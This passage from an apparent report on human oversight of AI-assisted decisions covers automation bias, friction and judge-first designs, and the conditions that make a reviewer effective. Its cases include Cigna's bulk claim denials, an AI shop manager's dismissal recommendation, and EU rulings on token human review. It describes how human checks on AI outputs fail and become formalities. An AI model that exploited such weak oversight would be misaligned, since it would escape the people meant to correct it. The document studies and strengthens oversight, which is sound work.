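Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's result also makes it possible to measure the AI's effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's first judgement, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. The article describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients and decided who needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% after. Without the first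 judgements, the hospital could not have known that the AI had not improved accuracy.

Having reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's proposal makes most sense when they have evidence that the AI lacks, because seeing the proposal early may lead them to neglect that evidence. If the AI is better at the task and the reviewer sees only the same data, judging first mainly preserves the reviewer's mistakes.

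### Alerts, recommendations, scores and evidence

The table shows five ways to present the same doubtful loan application.

| Content | Example | Advantage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare alert | "Check this application" | Gives the officer no answer to copy | The officer starts from nothing |
| Recommendation | "Refuse" | Quick to read | The officer has nothing to check |
| Score | "14% chance of default" | Separates close cases from clear ones | Misleads if it isn't a real probability |
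| Range | "14%, probably between 7% and 26%" | Shows how much data supports the score | Takes more explaining |
| Evidence | "Missed card payments in March, April and May" | The officer can check it | Takes time, and the selection can mislead |

Designers often combine these, and the crudest element can then influence the reviewer most. In the dog X-ray experiment, the radiologists saw the AI's score for each finding, plus a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked findings as present 48% of the time when the score was 60% to 65%, against 20% when it was 55% to 59%. Among those who made their own judgment before seeing the output, the figures were 40% and 25%. A small difference in score can't justify such a large jump, so the triangle was probably responsible for much of it. A bank that colours a 10.1% risk red and a 9.9% risk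 green encourages its officers to treat nearly identical applicants differently.

People also shift their answers towards an AI's score when it is shown without a coloured mark. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without seeing an AI's estimate. When they saw it, their answers fell on average about halfway between their own unaided estimate and the AI's. They shifted towards the AI's estimate whether this improved or worsened their answer, and they shifted further under time pressure.

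Showing a range with the score helps the reviewer judge how much to rely on it. Suppose the bank estimates a 14% risk of default because seven of 50 similar past borrowers defaulted. The true rate for such borrowers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. If the same 14% came from 5,000 borrowers, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 15%. If the bank's limit is 10%, the larger sample clearly supports refusal. With the smaller sample, the true rate could be under the limit, so whatever else the officer knows could reasonably change the decision.

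The evidence that such signals help is mixed. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it the right amount when estimating housing values. But in a 2021 experiment on meals, described below, a note that the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

The designer can also have the AI assemble the evidence without making a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared AI summaries with and without a recommendation in simulated medical emergencies with a countdown clock. Some participants' screens showed a summary of the patient's information, followed by a recommendation. In 134 of 408 such decisions, about a third, participants answered before the recommendation appeared. Participants rated both the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation as more helpful than no AI. For decisions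 this urgent, a well-organised summary may provide much of the benefit.

### Why explanations raise agreement

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even though wrong answers should have bad reasons that a reviewer could spot. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but explanations added nothing to the improvement.

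Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that checking every explanation is hard work, so people form a general impression of the AI's competence and use that to decide whether to follow it. The mere presence of an explanation can improve this impression. Even reviewers who read the explanation may learn little from it, because if the proposal is wrong, the model that got it wrong also wrote the explanation.

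Later work suggests that the type of explanation matters. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), participants estimated sale prices with an AI's help. The standard explanation, SHAP, lists how much each feature raised or lowered the AI's estimate, and it tended to pull people towards that estimate. The researchers also tried a version designed to highlight information that people would otherwise miss. Adding this version didn't pull people further towards the AI's estimate, and participants who saw both versions reduced their errors more than those who saw only SHAP.

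In medicine, a mark on an image can serve as an explanation because it sends the doctor back to the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, some said the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The trainees who had overlooked something found new evidence in the image, while those who only became more confident may have just felt reassured.

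A useful explanation is one that the reviewer can check against something other than the AI. A loan officer who reads "Income lowered the score by 0.12" can't tell whether 0.12 is right. If the explanation is "Monthly income £1,450, from the March payslip", the officer can open the payslip and may see that it covers only half a month.

### Deliberate friction

If people don't examine proposals closely, the designer can make it harder to accept one without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Depending on the design, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. Other participants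 saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With friction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, friction more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI still did much better. The three friction designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

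Overall accuracy hardly changed, so with friction people must have lost about as much accuracy on correct suggestions as they gained on wrong ones. Judging from the averages, people picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion immediately, and 67% with friction. Participants also tended to do worst on wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses a screen by asking its employees which one they prefer may well pick the one that leads them to accept the most mistakes.

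Friction that directs people's attention may work better than a plain delay. *First Impressions* also summarises a study by Li and colleagues that combined explanations with guided reflection in a task on predicting diabetes. People relied less on wrong advice and made more accurate decisions.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested another way to make people think harder. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They see it as broader than automation bias because the person stops reasoning and treats the answer as their own.

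Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

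In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident on average (77%, compared with 65% without the chatbot), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

The 79.8% figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are already prone to give to these puzzles, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The experiments didn't record participants' reasoning, so some may have considered the chatbot's short explanation and found it convincing.

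In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, while the other participants overrode 20.0%. They also accepted more of the correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), whereas the friction in the meal experiment seems to have reduced the benefit people got from correct advice. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, it's unclear from this experiment which mattered.

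Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends screens that encourage people to pause and show when the AI is uncertain, but the three experiments tested neither. Immediate feedback has better support but is hard to provide at work. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so feedback on refusals would have to come mainly from seeded cases.

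### When friction is worth its cost

The main objection to friction is that it slows down every good decision to catch a few bad ones. It can also be unnecessary, because people sometimes slow down by themselves when something looks odd. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), technologists who classified short stretches of sleep recordings with the help of suggestions took longer when the suggestion was wrong. A fixed delay therefore falls largely on cases that didn't need it.

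Suppose a bank's software proposes 1,000 loan refusals a month, of which 50 are wrong. A screen that adds two minutes to each review adds 33 hours of work a month. If officers then catch 50% of the wrong refusals instead of 30%, they save 10 more applicants from a wrong refusal, at 3.3 hours of review each, which many banks would accept. But if the screen also makes officers a little more suspicious of the AI, and they wrongly override an extra 1% of the correct refusals, they will approve nine or ten more loans that the bank should have refused, and the total number of errors will hardly change.

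The bank can do better by adding the friction only where errors are more common. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications are close to the limit, and these include 30 of the 50 wrong refusals. Adding two minutes to each of those 200 takes under seven hours. If the catch rate rises by the same amount, officers catch six more errors, which is about 1.1 hours of extra review per error. If they also wrongly override one more in every hundred correct proposals, they add fewer than two mistakes.

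Friction is also more useful when a mistake would be serious or permanent, and when the AI is often wrong. It is a poor choice in an emergency, where a 30-second wait may do more harm than the occasional bad suggestion, and for trivial decisions that are easy to reverse.

Many systems ask for a written reason only when the reviewer overrides the proposal, which makes disagreeing more work than accepting with one click. In the aneurysm study, a radiologist remarked that referring doctors were unsettled by an AI finding, so radiologists had to justify any contrary opinion. A bank that wants independent judgements should ask for a reason of the same length whether the reviewer accepts or overrides.

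### Defaults and slow motion

A screen can favour one answer by preselecting it, without giving the reviewer any information about the case. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Similarly, if "refuse" is already selected when a loan officer opens a file, an officer who is tired or unsure will tend to leave it selected.

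The way evidence is presented can change a judgement even when the facts stay the same. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz and colleagues, 2018), 88 elite football referees judged incidents from real matches, either at normal speed or in slow motion. The two groups were about equally accurate in deciding whether there had been a foul (61% at normal speed and 63% in slow motion), but the slow-motion group gave harsher cards.

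One explanation is that slow motion makes an action look more deliberate. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) found this effect in mock jurors who watched footage of a shooting. Those who saw it in slow motion felt that the gunman had more time to act. Seeing the footage at both speeds reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

IFAB's protocol for video review accounts for this by having referees use slow motion only for facts, such as where contact took place, and judge the intensity of a challenge at normal speed. Enlarging a detail can have a similar effect in office work. A missed payment enlarged in a red box looks worse than the same payment in a list of 60 payments, 57 of which were on time. The enlarged view helps the officer check that the payment was missed, but the officer needs the whole list to judge whether the applicant is reliable.

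### A screen for a loan refusal

Suppose an applicant wants to borrow £8,000, and the bank normally refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. The software proposes refusing the loan. Because the case is close to the 10% limit, the officer sees a screen with three steps.

| Step | What the officer sees | What the officer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The application, the full payment history, recent bank statements and any letters, with no score or coloured marks | Records "lend", "refuse" or "unsure", with the main reason |
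| Second | The proposal, the estimated risk with its range, the main reasons with links to the documents, and a list of what the software didn't use | Opens the documents behind any reason that conflicts with the first judgement |
| Last | The first judgement and the proposal side by side, with equal buttons for "lend", "refuse" and "ask for more information", none of them selected | Decides, and names the document that mattered most |

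In the first step, the officer notices that the applicant missed three card payments in the spring after losing a job, but that the last two statements show a new salary. A letter from the new employer arrived yesterday. The officer records "lend" and gives the salary as the reason.

The second step shows "Refuse: 14% chance of default, probably between 7% and 26%, based on 50 similar borrowers". Its reasons are the three missed payments and less than six months in the current job. It lists the employer's letter under "not used". The officer can now see that the disagreement is about how secure the new job is, since both assessments already account for the missed payments.

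The officer reopens the letter to check the terms of employment and finds that the job is permanent but has a probation period that ends in three weeks. In the last step, the officer chooses "ask for more information" and requests confirmation from the employer once the probation is over.

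## Giving the reviewer the power, knowledge and time to disagree

The loan officer in the last example put off a refusal that the software had proposed. A good screen helped, but the bank also had to give the officer permission to ask for more information, access to documents that the software hadn't used, and enough time to read them. Many reviewers lack at least one of these.

### Four conditions for a meaningful role

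When can a person who oversees an AI system actually reduce its risks? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer that the person must meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to see that something is wrong and which action would help.
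- **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which someone who is exhausted or has stopped paying attention can't.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to do what the role is for.

A broken stop button gives its user no causal power. An admissions officer with racist views could meet the first three conditions and use them to reject strong applicants whom the software had ranked highly. Effective authority, as the first section defined it, roughly covers these three conditions, so a reviewer may have it and still prefer not to reject a bad proposal.

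The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the need for each depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to ignore the software's ranking. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough for a particular job, so each organisation has to work that out.

| Condition | What the organisation must provide | How its absence looks |
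| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The right to stop the action, and a system that accepts a different decision | The software acts before the reviewer answers, or a manager routinely reverses overrides |
| Epistemic access | Evidence that doesn't come from the AI, training on its typical errors, and enough minutes per case | Reviewers approve cases in seconds without opening the file |
| Self-control | Breaks, varied work and a bearable workload | Reviewers catch fewer errors late in a shift |
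| Fitting intentions | Targets that match the role, and no penalty for a reasonable override | Reviewers privately doubt proposals that they approve |

Training works better if it includes the system's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training could become better at spotting them later. A vendor's demonstration in which the software is always right teaches staff to expect no errors.

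The work itself also affects whether people want to do it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that a designer can't stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

### How targets and blame discourage overrides

An organisation can take away a reviewer's power to disagree without changing any rule about overrides. Suppose a loan officer takes 3 minutes to accept a proposal but 12 to override one, because an override means reading more documents and phoning the applicant. If the bank expects an average of 4 minutes per case, the officer can override at most one case in nine. In general, if accepting takes *a* minutes, overriding takes *b* and the target is *T*, the largest share of cases that the officer can override is

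(*T* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

If the bank cuts the target to 3.5 minutes, the limit falls to one case in 18. An officer who finds more wrong proposals than that must miss the target or let some of them through. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

Blame has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer expects to pay a personal cost *A* for accepting a wrong proposal, *O* for overriding a correct one, and *R* for the paperwork that any override requires. A reviewer who considers only these costs will override when the probability that the proposal is wrong exceeds

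(*O* + *R*) / (*A* + *O*).

If wrongly overriding a proposal is as bad for the reviewer as wrongly accepting one, and overriding requires no paperwork, the reviewer will override any proposal that is more likely wrong than right. But a reviewer who wrongly accepts a proposal can often excuse it by saying "the software said so". If a wrongful override is four times as bad for the reviewer as a wrongful acceptance, the reviewer will override only when at least 80% sure the proposal is wrong. Paperwork that is half as bad as a wrongful acceptance raises this threshold to 90%. Sterz and colleagues write that reviewers who must file a report after an override may let an output stand if they think they can't explain their objection well.

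The equal paperwork suggested in the previous section would bring the threshold back to 80%. The bank can lower it further by treating both mistakes alike, unless one does customers more harm. But it shouldn't reward reviewers just for overriding. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. The hiring managers Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied tended to make worse hires the more they overrode. A manager should therefore check whether a reviewer's overrides were right rather than count them.

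A reviewer may also have two jobs that conflict. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both jobs fully. The organisation then has to say which comes first or give one of the jobs to somebody else.

### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

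The framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It turns the conditions into five questions that are more practical. Three concern monitoring: whether the information is available in time, whether the reviewer can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The other two concern intervention: whether the reviewer has the permission, skill and willingness to act, and whether the action is feasible at that moment, given its effort, cost and risk.

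These questions help identify the right fix. If a warning sits in a log that nobody opens, staff need a better display. If they see the warning but don't know what it means, they need training. If they understand it but would have to halt a production line to act on it, they need a less drastic option, such as setting one item aside.

As in the CT example, the framework divides oversight between people who see single cases and people who see many. In its hiring example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager who gets a warning about a bad transcript can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician compares scores across groups, and a compliance officer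 judges whether a difference is unfair. Either can stop the software.

When several people share the work of oversight, each may assume that another will act. The researchers found this risk between two formally designated overseers when they filled in their template for the hiring case, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't measure whether the resulting oversight prevents more harm.

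### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI when they are free to reject its advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money.

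The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic it used. The researchers told professionals with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had done or how much the applicant had repaid.

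The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the professionals' choices with the AI's recommendations:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 points, professionals' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100 points, AI's recommendations | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
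| Sums completed, professionals' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed, AI's recommendations | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and the AI didn't help. They followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers didn't hold out a separate group of applicants to test it on.

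The professionals didn't correct the discrimination. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the bias over nationality remained. With the generic version, they chose Italians less often. The generic version also moved choices towards men, though the team's accounts differ on how far. The conference paper reports that choices turned against women, whereas a passage in the full report describes only a weaker preference for them.

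The professionals rejected nearly half of the strongest recommendations, but their choices still moved closer to the AI's biases. They didn't single out the discriminatory advice for rejection. Their own preferences also affected whom they chose about as strongly with the AI as without it. An organisation therefore can't take frequent overrides as a sign that reviewers are removing bias.

The experiment gave reviewers full power to disagree and warned them about the generic AI, but it didn't give them the extra evidence or the incentive they needed. They saw only the same six characteristics that the generic AI used. They earned money for picking good performers rather than for being fair, and would have earned the most by following the generic AI. The results are strong evidence that a warning and a free choice aren't enough, but weaker evidence about reviewers with better information and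 a duty to prevent discrimination.

Real jobs may not give reviewers that duty either. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and more guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers this guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases. The data matter because an officer can have a defensible reason for each of 200 choices and still not notice that 140 of them went to men.

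### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. Cigna's system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

Consumer Action (2023) quotes the article's explanation that an algorithm compared each diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. This matching may not need AI in the modern sense, but the arrangement is the same, because software proposes a denial and a doctor makes it final. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's description: "We literally click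 and submit." According to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, internal records showed that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

Doctors would spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and 20,000 hours at four minutes each. Cigna's internal dashboards listed four minutes in early 2022 for a different task, deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to later reporting reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

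The Hospitalist reported that Cigna defended the system to CBS News, saying it uses technology to check the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. This defence is partly reasonable, because a doctor probably adds little to a check of whether two codes match. But Cigna denied these claims on medical grounds, and many states require a doctor to review such denials. If a case doesn't need a doctor's judgement, a doctor's signature misleads the patient about how the company decided.

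Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in California. They allege that it broke state insurance rules by failing to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, and that its algorithm frequently denies medically necessary care. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable". These claims are not court findings. The figures from company documents are better evidence, though they reached the public through journalists.

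At that speed, the doctors could hardly have caught an error that was visible only in the patient's file, though the speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Appeals wouldn't have caught every wrong denial either. The tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

### An AI manager and a dismissal

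At Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) reconstructs the case from the account of Andon Labs, which runs the experiment, and from reporting on the shop's internal logs.

Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, had written an attendance policy but later lost track of it. For months it responded to an employee's lateness with warnings and extra training. A member of the lab's staff then told it to search its records and reassess. According to the logs, Luna first recommended a formal warning. A human manager then described earlier offline conversations about the employee's performance and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna moved towards recommending dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it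 out.

Andon Labs presents the dismissal as a performance decision based on the shop's policy, while the reporting on the logs puts more weight on the staff's steering and Luna's poor memory. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and the lateness alone may well have justified the dismissal.

The manager had the power to decide and evidence that the AI didn't have, both of which reviewers often lack. But the manager added information and asked again instead of overriding the milder proposal. If the shop had stored only the last answer, its records would show a person agreeing with an AI, although the AI had first proposed something else. An organisation can prevent this by keeping every version of a proposal and whatever staff told the system in between. It should also treat a proposal that follows a leading question as partly the questioner's opinion.

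### The moral crumple zone

Luna's managers could have used the AI to avoid blame for a decision they had shaped. Elish's "moral crumple zone", introduced in the first section, describes the opposite danger. Her 2019 paper discusses accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which blame fell on the operators although people and machines shared control. Elish argues that, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person.

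One reply is that such blame is a mistake. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A reviewer who lacked any of these isn't responsible, whatever the record shows. Their account also allows several people to be responsible at once. The manager who set a four-second target is responsible for the missed errors if they knew what it would do and could have changed it. A designer who knowingly left the evidence off the screen is also responsible.

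Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. Read literally, that would excuse a doctor who didn't know what was in a file, even if the doctor had plenty of time to open it and chose not to. It makes more sense to ask what the reviewer could have found out with the time and access available. By that standard, a doctor with one second per claim has an excuse for missing an error, but perhaps not for signing as if they had reviewed the claim.

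Reviewers seem to notice when they lack a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how participants felt, not whether others would blame them. The result also suggests a risk, since people who feel that they can't affect the outcome may stop looking for errors.

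The reviewer isn't always the one blamed, either. The Californian plaintiffs sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed off. But reviewers can't count on that, so an organisation should write down before launch who is responsible for what. For example, the designer could be responsible for the evidence on the screen, the manager for the time allowed per case, and the reviewer for how they use that time.

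### Whether oversight rules protect bad algorithms

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. He argued that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. A rule that requires a human check can then do harm. It gives a government agency a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, and lets the agency point to the human check when somebody objects.

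Sterz and colleagues also mention critics who find it ironic that organisations often buy an AI system because they expect it to decide better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

A human check can also make problems harder to see. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most consequential failures of deployed AI often look like normal work, and one of their examples is human review that has become a formality. Their article is a perspective piece, so it doesn't estimate how common this is.

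There are good replies to Green, though none removes the problem. People do sometimes catch automated errors, and better designs can help them. Sterz and colleagues describe a design in which the software offers a set of answers with a chosen minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides; otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could give any answer.

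Another reply is that rejecting the algorithm leaves the decision to people, who have their own faults. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans and chose no better than chance. An agency should compare an algorithm and its reviewers with the staff who would otherwise decide.

Green's proposal accommodates both replies. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would make it show with evidence that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the case. If a design helps people catch errors, or if the existing staff are worse, the agency can show that in its evidence.

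A trial causes delay, and passing one can't guarantee good oversight later, because reviewers who know they are in an experiment may be more careful than they will be after a year of routine work. Failing a trial is more informative than passing one. A bank that ran the Joint Research Centre's experiment before buying the generic AI would have learned, without refusing any real applicants, that its lending officers didn't remove the discrimination.

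## What the law counts as a human decision

A bank whose lending officers fail such a trial may still have a legal reason to keep them in the process. In the EU, the UK and California, some rules on automated decisions apply only when no person is really involved. An officer's signature could therefore release the bank from having to tell applicants about the software or let them contest a refusal. Football's laws name the referee as the person who decides, but regulators and courts also look at what the person did before signing.

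### The GDPR and the token signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan normally counts as such an effect. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Even then, the company must protect the person's interests, usually by letting them ask for a human to look at the case.

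Europe's national regulators, working together as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". One click by an employee therefore doesn't take a decision outside the article, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A reviewer's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider all the relevant data.

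These guidelines are the regulators' interpretation, and a court could interpret the law differently. They also don't specify how long a review should take. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has tried to give more detail. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a complaint that court precedents are scarce. The draft covered human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. In the final version of July 2025, the AP expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports.

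In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but no amendment has yet passed. The proposal would loosen the exception for contracts. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected that a company could then justify automation merely because it had designed its service that way (Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*). A draft compromise among EU governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed a negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*). The change could still return in the negotiations.

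### Uber's drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and told the court that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had.

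The ruling therefore depended partly on proof. A company with careful reviewers could lose a similar case if it had no evidence of their care. In the Ola case, the court also treated the fraud scores and earnings profiles Ola generated about its drivers as automated decision-making, which entitled drivers to information about how the scores and profiles worked. So a company may be making decisions about people at a stage it regards as only data analysis.

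The AP went much further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the AP's finding that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the AP on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

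Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company maintains that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*.

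The fine doesn't establish how much human involvement is enough, because the AP found none. But the AP treated even temporary deactivations as decisions, because drivers lost income during them. By the same reasoning, the payment freeze described in the first section could itself be an automated decision if it hurts the customer enough.

For platform workers, EU lawmakers have largely closed the loophole. The Platform Work Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) points out that the directive's rules on human review also cover decisions that software only supports.

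### When a score is already a decision

The most important European judgment on this subject concerned SCHUFA, a credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was low.

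The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, an applicant would usually have no way to get the score explained. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, and the lender usually couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

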